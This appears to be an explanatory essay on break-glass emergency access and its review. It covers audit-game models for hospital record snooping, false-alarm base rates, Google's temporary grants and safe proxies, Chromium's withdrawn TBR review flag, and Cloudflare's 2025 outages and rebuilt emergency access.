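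Jeremiah Blocki, Nicolas Christin and colleagues modelled this kind of problem in *Audit Games* (2013). An organisation first commits to a policy on how often it will inspect each possible target. A potential misuser, who knows the policy but not which inspections will take place, then picks the most rewarding target. To find its best policy, the organisation takes each target in turn and works out which policy would serve it best among those that would lead the misuser to choose that target. It then keeps the best of these policies.

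The organisation in this model also chooses how severe the penalty is, and Blocki and colleagues assume that harsher penalties hurt the organisation too. Without that assumption, it could seemingly set a very severe penalty and do hardly any reviews. The assumption seems realistic for a hospital. If the only penalty is dismissal, the hospital may lose a nurse it badly needs over a single lapse, and managers may become reluctant to find anyone guilty. That would make a review less likely to identify misuse, so the harsher penalty could deter less.

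*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), by Chao Yan, Bradley Malin and colleagues including Fabbri, brought the model closer to how hospitals work. Monitoring software produces different types of alert, for example when an employee opens the record of a colleague or of someone with the same surname. Reviewers rarely have time to check them all. If they always begin with the most serious type, they may never reach the last one, and a misuser can safely do things that trigger only that type. Yan and colleagues therefore have reviewers randomise the order, using probabilities that account for how a misuser would respond.

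In *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2020), Yan, Malin and colleagues added a warning that appears when an employee tries to open a record. The employee can then stop or carry on. A warning can make a small number of reviews more effective.

Suppose misuse is worth €100 to an employee, the penalty is €500, and reviewers always recognise misuse. The hospital has to review more than 20% of suspicious accesses to deter it, but can only manage 10%. The expected penalty is €50, so the employee goes ahead. Now suppose the hospital shows a warning for 48% of suspicious accesses, chosen at random, and uses all its reviews on people who continue after a warning. The chance of a review after a warning is 10 ÷ 48, or about 21%, which makes the expected penalty about €104. Employees who see the warning stop, and the hospital prevents almost half of the misuse without more reviews.

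However, an employee who sees no warning knows that there will be no review. Warning everyone wouldn't help either, because the chance of a review after a warning would go back to 10% and nobody would have a reason to stop. Break-glass screens that always show the same warning have this weakness unless the hospital reviews enough of the accesses that follow.

These models depend on numbers that no hospital has, such as how much an employee values reading a neighbour's record. They also assume that misusers know the policy and calculate well. Real logs can supply the number and types of alerts for a test, but they can't show how employees would have reacted to a different policy. The email trial is better evidence on that question, even though it tested only one simple message. Despite these doubts, reviewers should still concentrate on the most tempting records and leave some chance of review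 for all the others.

### Why most alarms are false

Some hospitals use software to detect suspicious accesses, but most of the accesses it flags can be legitimate even when its error rates are low. Suppose staff override the normal access rules 10,000 times, and 50 of those overrides are misuse. A detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate overrides will correctly flag 45 cases and raise 199 false alarms (2% of the other 9,950). About 82% of the 244 flagged overrides will therefore be legitimate.

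False alarms outnumber real ones because legitimate overrides are far more common than misuse. Better detection of misuse hardly changes this, as the following variations show.

| Detector, applied to 10,000 overrides with 50 cases of misuse | Misuse flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 50 | 199 | 20% |
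| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |

The detector is still useful because about one in five or six alarms is a case of misuse, compared with one in 200 overrides picked at random. At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes about 20 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 overrides would take 833. But the hospital has to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, because a manager who disciplines people based on an alarm alone will usually punish someone innocent.

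Filtering out overrides that the hospital's records explain could remove some of the false alarms. If the records explain 95% of the legitimate overrides and none of the misuse, about 500 legitimate ones remain. The detector would wrongly flag 2% of these, or about ten, and more than 80% of its alarms would be real. This is the best case, because the detector may wrongly flag the same unusual but innocent accesses that the records can't explain, such as a specialist helping out on another ward. If all 199 false alarms are among the unexplained accesses, the filter removes none of them.

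Results from artificial tests are hard to apply to a real hospital for the same reason. Yeng and colleagues reviewed 18 studies that used machine learning to find suspicious behaviour by health care staff, and compared several methods on simulated logs of patient records. They measured precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, which is the share of misuse that the method catches. In one comparison, the best precision was 65.5%, from a decision tree, which classifies each case through a series of simple questions. The best recall was 97.7%, but from a different method. When they trained the methods on examples of both malicious and harmless behaviour, three methods reached a precision of 99.8%.

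Precision depends heavily on how common misuse is in the test. If half of the 10,000 overrides in the example were misuse, the original detector would flag 4,500 of them correctly and only 100 wrongly, giving it a precision of 98%, compared with 18% when there are 50 cases. A hospital considering such software should therefore ask for its false-alarm rate on a real log and multiply that rate by the number of legitimate accesses its own staff make.

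Researchers also have to choose a pattern for simulated misuse, and a method can do well simply by learning that pattern. Real snoopers may behave differently, particularly once they know what the software detects. Using real cases avoids this problem, but hospitals have few confirmed ones, and these tend to be conspicuous, like the case of the 85 employees who opened the same celebrity's record. Software trained on that case would learn to detect many people opening one record, and could easily miss one person reading a former partner's file.

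### When a person can read every case

An organisation that uses emergency access three times a month can avoid most of these problems by reviewing every case. It doesn't need a detector or a sampling policy, because a reviewer can spend an hour on each case and finish in a morning. Because every case is reviewed, even a modest penalty will deter most employees, provided that the reviewer recognises misuse reasonably often.

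The reviewer can also make checks that would be impossible with 10,000 cases, such as whether there was an outage at the time and whether the person was on duty. Best of all, the reviewer can call the employee and ask whether they used the access. If they didn't, someone has stolen their password or card. The reviewer has to use a separate channel for this, because a thief who controls the employee's email account would reply that everything is fine.

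A stolen credential is also easier to spot when emergency access is rare. If a thief uses emergency access five times in one night, the monthly total goes from three to eight. On a system with 10,000 uses a month, the same five would add 0.05%, and nobody would notice. A small system can even alert a person every time someone uses emergency access, so that the organisation can discover the misuse within minutes. With 10,000 uses a month, such an alert would go off about every four minutes, day and night.

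A low number of emergency accesses doesn't help much against an employee who misuses a real emergency. During an outage, an engineer might have good reason to enter a customer database and then also copy a friend's account details. The engineer was on duty, and anyone phoned to confirm the emergency could honestly do so. To catch the misuse, the reviewer needs a record of what the engineer did after getting in, and enough technical knowledge to see that copying the account details had nothing to do with the repair.

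## Google's temporary access grants and audited emergency bypass

Google tries to keep emergency access to its most sensitive systems so rare that a person can examine every use. Its engineers mostly work through tools that run a limited set of commands, and ask for broader access only when those tools can't do the job. In *How Google Protects Its Production Services* (2024), Google calls such requests "exceedingly rare" for the most sensitive systems. Almost everything published about the arrangement comes from Google or its employees, and none of them give numbers for these requests or for uses of emergency access.

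### Three ways to change a live system

A Google project named Zero Touch Prod allows three ways of changing a live system. Automation can make the change without a person, software can check a person's change before it takes effect, or the person can use an audited break-glass mechanism. ("Prod" is short for production, the live systems that customers use.)

Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, gave examples of outages that the project should prevent. Both were site reliability engineers, Google's term for the people who keep its services running. In one example, an engineer wants to shut down a service on a group of machines that no customers are using, but mistypes the group's name and shuts the service down where customers need it. In another, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data from some servers, but an error in the script deletes data on every server.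 An engineer, or an attacker with an engineer's password, could also cause an outage on purpose.

The risk of a major outage grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assumed that each service has 14 engineers, each with a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. One team then has about a 1.4% chance of at least one such outage. With 100 services and 1,400 engineers, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75%. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows why standing access that causes little trouble at a small company can be dangerous at a large one.

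Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, staff set criteria for which outages were relevant to the project, applied them to a sample of postmortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated the findings to all postmortems. Czapiński and Wolafka also say that the savings from fewer outages were much larger than the cost of adopting the project.

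The estimate is hard to check because their slides include neither the criteria nor the number of postmortems. It is also unclear what the 13% is a share of. Google refers to all the outages it evaluated, while Czapiński and Wolafka refer to outages "in scope". If only half of all outages were in scope, the project could have helped with 6.5% of the total. The people who read the postmortems also knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easy to believe a check would have caught it. The estimate doesn't seem to subtract outages the new tools might cause or prolong. Still, software is good at catching typing errors and faulty scripts, so a figure of this size is plausible. But it covers the whole project, so it doesn't measure how well the break-glass route works.

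### One temporary grant

Google runs most of its programs on a system called Borg, where permissions belong to roles. A member of a service's role can read, change or delete the service's data and run code with its authority. Google has been replacing permanent membership of these roles with eligible membership, which only lets an engineer request access. Google calls this form of just-in-time access "access on demand".

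Suppose a storage service fails, and the on-call engineer finds damaged data that the usual tools can't repair. The engineer is eligible to join the service's role and asks to do so temporarily, giving a business justification. If the service is sensitive enough, the justification has to refer to an ongoing production emergency. A second authorised person reads the request. If that person approves it, the engineer joins the role for a limited time, typically less than a day, after which the membership ends automatically. While the engineer repairs the data, Google logs the actions and monitors them for signs of a stolen account.

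Google then reviews how the access was used. Its "foundational" services are the most security-critical ones, including the systems that establish who its users and employees are. Grants for these are so few that a security team checks each one. For other services, Google requires a periodic audit to look for patterns in the requests.

As with the emergency account that Bistolfi and colleagues propose, a thief who steals the engineer's password gets nothing without a colleague's approval.

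A grant is still broad while it lasts, so an engineer can do far more with it than the repair requires. Google therefore prefers to give engineers access to particular commands instead of a whole role.

### Safe proxies

Google uses safe proxies, tools that run a fixed set of checked commands for a person or program. The live system accepts calls only from the proxy, so an engineer can't avoid the checks by connecting directly. A company could put the same limits on an AI agent.

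In Google's example, an engineer wants to stop a program running on Borg. The engineer types the usual command with the proxy's name in front of it. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer is in the administrator group. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group, the lead administrators. It then runs the command and returns the result.

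Google can set different rules for different commands. A proxy might let an engineer check how much memory a service is using without approval, but require approval to delete files. It can also limit how fast a change happens. If an engineer mistakenly orders every server to restart, the proxy can restart them gradually, which gives someone time to notice.

Approving a single command is a stronger check than approving a temporary role, because the approver can see exactly what will happen and doesn't have to trust the engineer for several hours. Beekley and Bird (2022) describe this practice on their own team at Google in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*. An engineer sends a colleague the command and the reason for it, and if the colleague agrees, the engineer can run that command once.

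Most Google employees have no shell access to live machines. A shell is a text window where engineers can type any command, and they traditionally used it for repairs. Google has given teams with predictable needs small tools that do only what they require. Teams that can't predict their needs send commands through a proxy. When something fails in a way their instructions don't cover, they can run an unusual command if another authorised person approves it. A few teams that work on the lowest layers of the system have kept shell access, but they also need a second person's approval.

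Safe proxies also add risks. If a proxy fails, engineers can't reach the systems behind it, so Google runs several copies. An error in the proxy's rules can block authorized people or let in others. An attacker might also try to take over the proxy, since so many commands pass through it. To reduce this danger, Google gives the proxy no high privileges of its own and has it pass on the identity of the person who made the request.

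### A second approver, even in an emergency

Under the rule Google calls multi-party authorization, a second authorised person must approve a request before it takes effect. Google applies this rule to foundational services even in emergencies. Google says the aim is to protect against employees who abuse their access and attackers who take over an employee's account. If emergencies were exempt, either could get in alone by declaring one. The damage could also spread, because someone who controls the systems that establish identity may be able to pose as anyone else.

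Requiring a second engineer's approval can greatly reduce the risk from compromised computers. If an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any one engineer's computer, they have about a 13% chance of taking over at least one on a team of 14, which is enough if engineers can act alone. If the attacker needs two, one to make the request and one to approve it, the chance falls to about 0.8%.

This calculation assumes that an attacker has to break into each computer separately. Barrett and colleagues point out that coworkers usually have the same centrally managed workstations, so someone who can break into one may be able to break into all of them. For very risky operations, they suggest also having the engineer confirm the request on a secured phone. A dishonest engineer could still confirm their own request, so a company worried about both compromised workstations and dishonest engineers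 needs the phone confirmation and a second person's approval.

The approver also has to be willing to refuse. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may find it hard to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or independently auditing some or all approvals.

The main objection to a second approver is delay. In the earlier example of an outage that costs $10,000 a minute, approval was worth waiting for only if it came within five minutes. Beekley and Bird say that a colleague's approval takes about a minute, well within that limit. They mention this in passing, not as a measurement, but it is believable for a company with other engineers awake. Czapiński and Wolafka assume two people on call at a time for each service. A small company with one engineer on call would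 wait much longer for approval.

### When the approval system is down

A second person can't approve anything if the approval system has failed. Google therefore makes one exception: during a lockout, an engineer may open a shell on a live machine alone. Google creates the keys for this through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so an attacker who has taken over an engineer's computer can't copy them. It records the complete session whenever someone uses a key.

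*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a company-wide announcement in September 2012 set off a series of failures in Google's internal password manager. Staff eventually needed a power drill to regain access.

Beekley and Bird's team uses break-glass access only when an incident requires an immediate change, the normal tools are down or can't make the change, the approval process is also down, and the engineer is someone who should have access to the system. These four conditions are unlikely to occur together by chance, but Beekley and Bird point out that one outage could take down several of the services involved.

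Czapiński and Wolafka describe smaller steps to try first. If the approval service fails, the engineer can contact the team that runs it, or ask to act alone with a justification that will probably alert the security staff. If the proxy works but can't reach its log storage, the proxy's team can have it save logs locally. The engineer asks for temporary membership of the role only when the proxy is down. A company that planned only for a total failure would have to give up all its checks whenever one of them broke.

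Google advises that emergency credentials should not depend on the usual login services, which may be part of the outage. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a credential, but the credential may expire before the outage ends, so Google accepts the additional risk of a longer lifetime. Rogers, for example, took about 14 hours to find the cause of its outage, and a 12-hour credential issued at the start would have expired by then.

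Barrett and colleagues also recommend allowing one form of break-glass access only from "panic rooms", places with additional controls on who can enter, although Google normally gives no one extra trust for being on the company's network. At Rogers, engineers had to travel to reach the equipment, so a company that relies on panic rooms should have staff close to them.

People also forget procedures they rarely use. Google recommends a maximum interval between practice sessions and lets a team lead excuse someone who does similar work regularly. It also built an emergency mode into the Chrome browser extensions that its engineers already use for remote access, so they have less to learn under stress. Beekley and Bird's team practises the break-glass process regularly, though it almost never needs it.

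### Review by the team and by a central group

Barrett and colleagues describe two kinds of audit at Google. The first checks whether engineers follow good practice, and Google usually leaves it to the engineers' own team. A team might review the break-glass uses from the last on-call shift in its weekly meeting. Teammates know what the commands do and what the outage required, so they can notice when a colleague keeps accessing something the work doesn't require.

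The second kind is meant to find intruders, and Google tends to give it to a central group. An attacker may break into one team's systems and use them to reach another's. Each team might see one or two odd actions and think little of them, but someone who can see every team's logs may recognise a pattern. The central group can also set up alerts that few employees know about.

Each kind of reviewer makes up for a weakness in the other. A teammate may be a close friend of the person under review, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, while an outsider may not know enough about the system to tell a repair from a theft. On Beekley and Bird's team, a central team visits after every use of emergency access and asks for a good reason, so the engineer can't count on friendly colleagues to let it pass.

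Google uses structured justifications to make central review manageable. The engineer or support worker has to give a reference, such as a bug, ticket or customer case number, which software can check against other records. For example, if a support worker opens a customer's payment details and gives a case number, the software can confirm that this customer opened that case. The Norwegian hospital systems accepted a full stop as a reason, which software could not check.

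Safe proxies make review fairly easy, because the log lists each command that someone ran. A shell session is much harder to review, because a log entry showing that an engineer opened one doesn't show what they did in it. Some systems save the commands a person types, but Barrett and colleagues say that a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many of these systems. Even a complete recording can be hard to follow. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to understand it, and an engineer can run several sessions over one connection, which mixes up their records.

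This is an awkward problem for break-glass access because engineers need a shell most when something has failed in a way nobody planned for. The most powerful access therefore tends to leave the least useful log. Google's full recordings of lockout sessions help somewhat, but a reviewer may need hours and a good knowledge of the system to understand one, so reviewing them is practical only if there are few.

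Barrett and colleagues' warning that audits can become rubber stamps therefore applies to Google too. Their mostly cultural remedy is for the people who use live systems to value a good log and have an incentive to improve it. They do not report how often Google's reviewers find a use unjustified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews are strict.

### Repeated use as a sign of a missing tool

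Google also uses the reviews to reduce the need for emergency access. If an engineer had to break the glass for a task, Barrett and colleagues take this as a sign that the normal tools should offer a safer way to do it. Google says its audits of temporary grants have the same goal.

Beekley and Bird's team ranks the ways of changing a live system by how much access they give a person, starting with the least. Full automation comes first, followed by a tool that guides the engineer, then a single command that a colleague has approved, and finally break-glass access. When the automation can't handle a change, the team files a request for the missing feature, or a bug report if the automation should have handled it.

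The team doesn't build all the automation it asks for. It has a few credentials that someone must replace periodically, and they involve several teams' systems. Automating the job would save perhaps a couple of hours a year, so engineers still do it by hand with a colleague's approval. This seems sensible, since a rare manual task carries little risk when a second person is watching.

The team began enforcing the ranking at the start of 2022, and Beekley and Bird report that its use of approved manual commands fell by half compared with the year before. This is the closest figure to a published count, but it is only relative, so the drop could have been from ten to five or from 1,000 to 500. It covers one team and excludes break-glass access. Some of the drop may also have come from engineers postponing work they would previously have done by hand.

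Google can close such gaps more easily than the Norwegian hospitals could, because its engineers can often build the missing tool themselves. They also have to explain to colleagues why they worked without it.

Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how often each team uses emergency procedures for non-emergencies and showing the results on a dashboard. Google therefore probably has at least some of the figures it doesn't publish.

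### The same bypass for new code

An engineer can also change a live system by installing new code, so Google controls that route too. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2024) describes a check made before Borg starts a program. By default, the program must come from reviewed code in an approved location, and its settings must also have been reviewed. Without this check, an engineer who couldn't read customers' data directly could write a program to do it.

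During an outage, engineers may need to change settings faster than this process allows, for example to send traffic away from a failing system. Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues therefore recommend a break-glass mechanism for new code in *Deploying Code*. They want its use to be rare, and each use to trigger an alarm and a quick audit.

At Google, a developer can override the check with an emergency flag and a written justification. The flag also serves as a backup when the check itself fails and would block everything. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A reviewer can then read exactly what the developer ran, which is much better evidence than a recording of a shell session.

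A program that a developer starts with the emergency flag keeps running after the emergency, unlike a temporary grant, which expires. At least once a day, Google's software looks for running programs that don't meet the current rules, including these, and notifies their owners. An unreviewed program may keep running until its owner acts.

Google mentions a justification for using the flag but no second approver. Foundational services presumably require one, since Google says nobody can access them alone, even in an emergency, except in a lockout. For other services, a developer may be able to run unreviewed code alone and explain it afterwards.

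Google also sells a version of this check to its cloud customers. Google's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that a customer's engineer can override the check by adding a label to the program's settings, and that the system logs the override. The customer has to arrange any alert or audit, so overrides go unreviewed if nobody looks at the log.

Google's less drastic option for urgent code is to review it twice. *Emergencies*, part of Google's public guide to code review, allows a fast review for a small change that fixes a serious bug for users or closes a major security hole. The reviewer concentrates on whether the change resolves the emergency. Once the emergency is over, someone reviews the code again more thoroughly. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs write in *Critique* that if even a fast review is too slow, the programmer can force the change into Google's shared code and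 have someone review it later.

### Chromium's "To Be Reviewed" flag

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, had a similar flag called "To Be Reviewed" (TBR) for years and then withdrew it. Chromium developers normally need approval from an owner of each part of the code they change. With TBR, a developer could add a change at once and name someone to review it afterwards. The developer then had to address any comments in a follow-up change.

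Chromium's *Code Reviews* allowed developers to use the TBR flag to undo a recent change that had broken something or to restore a change that owners had already approved. They could also use it for documentation updates and for mechanical edits across many parts of the code, provided someone had reviewed these first. They were not supposed to use it just because a change was urgent or a reviewer was slow. TBR was therefore mostly a convenience for changes that seemed safe, and only partly an emergency route.

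Some developers used TBR more freely. In *PSA*, a message to Chromium's developers, Abd-El-Malek (2013) told them to stop using it for changes they considered too simple to review, or because a reviewer was away. One owner replied that most of the TBR changes they received were ones the author thought trivial. Another developer often found their name on changes they had received no email about, so the later review might never have happened. But slow reviews gave developers a reason to avoid the normal process. One complained of waiting four or five days for an owner to approve fewer than ten lines.

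The record was also unreliable. Gable (2018) explained in *RFC*, a proposal to simplify the flag, that the name in the TBR line didn't have to match any of the change's actual reviewers. In the discussion, one developer hoped that most people never used TBR, while another used it quite often for trivial changes. These are a few people's impressions, and Chromium's documents don't show how common TBR use was.

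Chromium first made changes approved only by their author more visible. Its *Mandatory Code-Review and OWNERS* announced that from late 2020 a service would automatically file a bug report for each one. Chromium blocked them altogether on 24 March 2021. Its *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that missing reviews and missing owner approval both affect the integrity of Chrome's code, and that developers had used TBR to avoid the owners. It also says that Google employees bypassed review more often than outside contributors. It doesn't mention a particular incident that led to the decision.

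Chromium replaced the flag with separate arrangements for its different uses.

| Type of change | Arrangement from March 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Undoing a change without further edits | A program called Rubber Stamper can approve it |
| Copying a reviewed change to another version of the code | Rubber Stamper can approve it within 14 days |
| Large mechanical edits across the code | One special approval replaces those of the individual owners, but a second person must still review each change |
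| Documentation | Normal review |
| Break-glass situations | A few people can add changes directly |

Rubber Stamper approves only changes that software can show to be harmless, much as an organisation approves a standard change once in advance. Reviewers then don't have to read changes they would always accept. Chromium's leaders could have treated documentation the same way, but a majority decided that better documentation was worth the slower process.

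The program can't give an owner's approval. If it could, anyone able to undo a change could quietly remove a security fix without involving another person. Chromium's *Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole* (2020) records that developers took away the program's power to override owners that December.

Even with mandatory review, a developer could get a change to Chromium's main code approved and then upload a new version, and the old approval carried over. After reports of problematic changes going in without review, Clinton (2022) announced in *PSA* that approvals would no longer carry over if the new version added or removed a file. The new rule did not cover later edits to files already in the change.

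## Cloudflare's 2025 outages and the rebuilding of its emergency access

When its network failed on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had a weaker fallback than Google, which keeps offline keys in case its approval system fails. Cloudflare carries web traffic for its customers and filters out attacks. It protects its internal tools with the same products it sells, so some staff couldn't reach the tools they needed to repair the network. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, after engineers made a small change that could have waited, using a switch that takes effect worldwide within seconds.

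### A login system that ran on the failed network

The November outage began with a change to database permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explained in a postmortem that day that the change doubled the size of a file its software uses to recognise bots. Cloudflare sends a fresh copy of this file to its whole network every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a size limit and crashed the core proxy, the software that handles requests to customers' websites, so visitors saw error pages.

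Cloudflare's own login system also relied on the core proxy. This created a circular dependency, in which the repair needed the thing that was broken:

1. Cloudflare's staff open internal applications through a product called Cloudflare Access, which checks their identity and device, according to Pitts, Aggarwal and Hancock, in *Securing Cloudflare with Cloudflare*.
2. Access relied on Workers KV, a data store that Cloudflare also sells.
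3. Requests to Workers KV passed through the core proxy.
4. When the core proxy failed, Workers KV returned errors and most new logins to Access failed.
5. An engineer who had to log in to repair the proxy therefore needed a working proxy.

When a login to Access failed, the user saw an error page and never reached the application that Access protected. This kept out engineers as well as intruders. People who had already logged in could carry on, so an engineer's ability to help depended partly on having a session open when the outage began.

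At 13:05, about an hour and a half after the first errors, engineers broke the circular dependency by making Workers KV and Access fall back to an older version of the proxy, where the fault did less damage. Some engineers evidently still had enough access to do this. Core traffic was mostly back by 14:30.

According to Cloudflare's December repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), security systems kept staff from tools they needed in both outages, and circular dependencies added to the delay in some cases. Cloudflare doesn't name the tools or say how many minutes this cost. Diagnosis was also slow in November. For a while the database alternated between good and bad versions of the bot file, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. They weren't confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. Better access might have helped them identify it sooner,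 but the lockout probably explains only part of the three hours.

Customers also faced a circular dependency. To move their traffic elsewhere through Cloudflare's dashboard, they had to log in by passing Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which was down. Customers with standing access, through either an open session or an API token (a long-lived credential for programs), could still make changes.

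Customers who managed to bypass Cloudflare had their own emergency changes to review. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for them, including who had approved the changes and whether services set up "just for now" had become permanent.

Cloudflare had a similar failure six years earlier. In July 2019 a faulty firewall rule took down every service behind the firewall for 27 minutes, including services that engineers needed to fix the problem, according to BYU's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, a summary of the company's report.

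### Keeping the emergency route separate

A backup route helps only if it doesn't fail along with the normal one. In its outage of 4 October 2021, Facebook lost both its main network and its out-of-band network, a separate way to reach equipment when the main network is down (Facebook, 2021). Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where they lost more time because Facebook makes the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access.

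Facebook considers the slower recovery worth accepting for better everyday security. That is a reasonable defence of the locked doors, but Facebook doesn't explain why the backup network failed too. With a fully independent backup network, the engineers might not have had to travel, though Facebook would have had to secure that network as well.

Microsoft advises organisations that use Entra ID, its login service, to create at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on any other login system. These accounts should use a different login method from the other administrators' accounts. If administrators normally confirm logins on their phones, for example, the emergency accounts could use physical security keys, which would still work when the phone network is down. Microsoft suggests storing the keys in fireproof safes in separate places.

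Microsoft also advises exempting the emergency accounts from every sign-in rule that could block them. For example, a company might allow logins only from devices that its management software has checked. If that software fails, the rule locks everyone out. Because the exemption removes a layer of protection, the company has to make up for it with the physical key, the safe, a designated secure computer and an alert each time someone logs in.

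By default, Microsoft advises against tying an emergency account to one employee. The login record then shows that someone used the account, but not who, unless the company also records who opened the safe. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative for greater accountability. Neither kind helps much if Entra ID is down, and Microsoft notes that most organisations need separate emergency accounts for other critical systems.

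### The urgent change and the quick change

On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0, TechInformed reported.

Cloudflare's (2025) postmortem of the December outage describes two changes. The company's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it looks for attacks. In the urgent change, engineers began raising the size limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte to protect more React sites. They released this change gradually.

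During the release, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. They did this through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout.

Engineers sent the instruction at 08:47, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Websites that used both the older version of the proxy and a standard set of firewall rules began returning errors. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The outage affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes, according to the repair plan. The postmortem gives 28% as a share of web traffic,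 a different measure because some sites get far more visits than others.

The harmless-looking change reached servers faster than the urgent one because of the tool the engineers used. They switched off the test rules with a killswitch, which Cloudflare built to disable a faulty firewall rule quickly. The killswitch gets its instructions from the global configuration system, which sends them to all servers almost at once. That speed makes sense when a bad rule is blocking customers' traffic. Under the cost-of-delay rule, there was little reason for it here, because leaving an unneeded test tool broken for another hour would have done very little harm.

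The engineers followed the written procedure, and the killswitch had worked in several earlier incidents. But they had never used it on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The killswitch correctly skipped that set, and then an error that had been there for years made another piece of code crash when it tried to read the missing results.

A written procedure of this kind works much like a standard change, and its advance approval is sound only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. Rogers made a similar mistake when it lowered its upgrade's risk rating because of earlier successes.

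The blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) defends killswitches as useful in unforeseen trouble but points out that every such feature adds new ways to fail. It also warns against reading much into two outages so close together, because random events often cluster. That is a fair point about the timing, but Cloudflare found that instant worldwide configuration changes were behind both outages. Willison (2019) noted in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that the faulty firewall rule of 2019 had also skipped most of the usual gradual release, so that protections against new attacks could go out quickly.

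Speed also helped end the December outage, because the reversal reached the whole network in about a minute. Slowing down all configuration changes would slow down repairs too. But if engineers had tried the killswitch on 1% of the network first, the same error would have affected roughly 0.3% of traffic, assuming the vulnerable sites were evenly spread, and reversing the change would have been less urgent.

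### Repairs to the network and the emergency route

After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and undo them. It finished the repair programme in the spring and announced this on 1 May in *Code Orange* (2026).

Configuration changes now mostly go out in stages, as new software already did. A tool named Snapstone packages a change, releases it gradually while monitoring the network's health, and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. Engineers can use it for data files like the one that failed in November and switches like the one in December. Cloudflare says this applies "in most cases", so some changes can presumably still reach the whole network at once. It doesn't say which ones, or who may decide to skip the stages.

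One of the repairs itself caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) describe in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* how engineers automated the risky manual job of removing customers' internet addresses on request. An error made the new program treat all addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare as due for removal. It withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it.

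At that pace, the program would have withdrawn all the addresses in a little over three hours. The gradual pace gave people time to notice, but nothing stopped the program automatically. The system meant to restore the earlier state quickly wasn't ready yet either, and engineers didn't restore the last of the addresses until 23:03, about five hours after the first withdrawals.

Cloudflare also rebuilt its break-glass access. Before the programme, only a handful of people could use it, and only for a limited set of tools. Engineers reviewed the tools they need to observe the network, find faults and change live systems. They then built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Some of these may resemble Google's safe proxies, but Cloudflare doesn't describe what they allow.

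Cloudflare still depends on its own products. On 3 December 2026, new Cloudflare Tunnel connections and new device registrations with WARP, its software for users' computers and phones, could fail, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare Tunnel and WARP Registration Issues* (2026). Nothing suggests that Cloudflare's own staff lost access that day, but the backup routes are meant for faults of this sort.

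### What a drill can find

Cloudflare tested its new procedures in small teams and then in a drill for the whole engineering organisation on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 participants. It also has software that keeps the emergency routes working between drills.

Both are necessary because they find different faults. Suppose an emergency account stops working about once a year, perhaps because somebody changed a sign-in rule. Microsoft recommends testing such accounts at least every 90 days. At that interval, a fault that appears at a random moment would go unnoticed for 45 days on average, and the account would be broken about 12% of the time. A daily automatic test would reduce that to about 0.1%, but it can't show whether an engineer woken at night remembers where the key is.

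A drill can also miss a circular dependency, because a backup login that depends on the normal network will still work while that network is running. To find the dependency, the organisers have to cut participants off from the normal systems, or at least from the parts under test. Cloudflare doesn't say whether it did this in April, how long people took to get in, or how many failed.

Facebook regularly practised for large failures by taking whole data centres or regions offline. The practice helped engineers bring services back safely in 2021, but they had never simulated the loss of the backbone that connected all the data centres.

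### The price of letting more people in

When 18 services may need repair at once, limiting emergency access to a handful of people leaves most services without one of their own specialists in the group, and the few who can get in become a bottleneck. But each additional person could misuse the access or have it stolen.

As in the estimate for Google's engineers, small risks add up. If each person with emergency access has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing it or having it stolen, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 0.5% with five people and 18% with 200. (More than 200 people took part in Cloudflare's drill, but that doesn't mean all of them have emergency access.)

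If the cases are independent, requiring a second approver would cut the 18% to about 1.7%. That is still more than three times the risk with five people who can each act alone. Cloudflare could reduce the damage further by giving each team emergency access only to its own service, so a thief would get into one service instead of 18.

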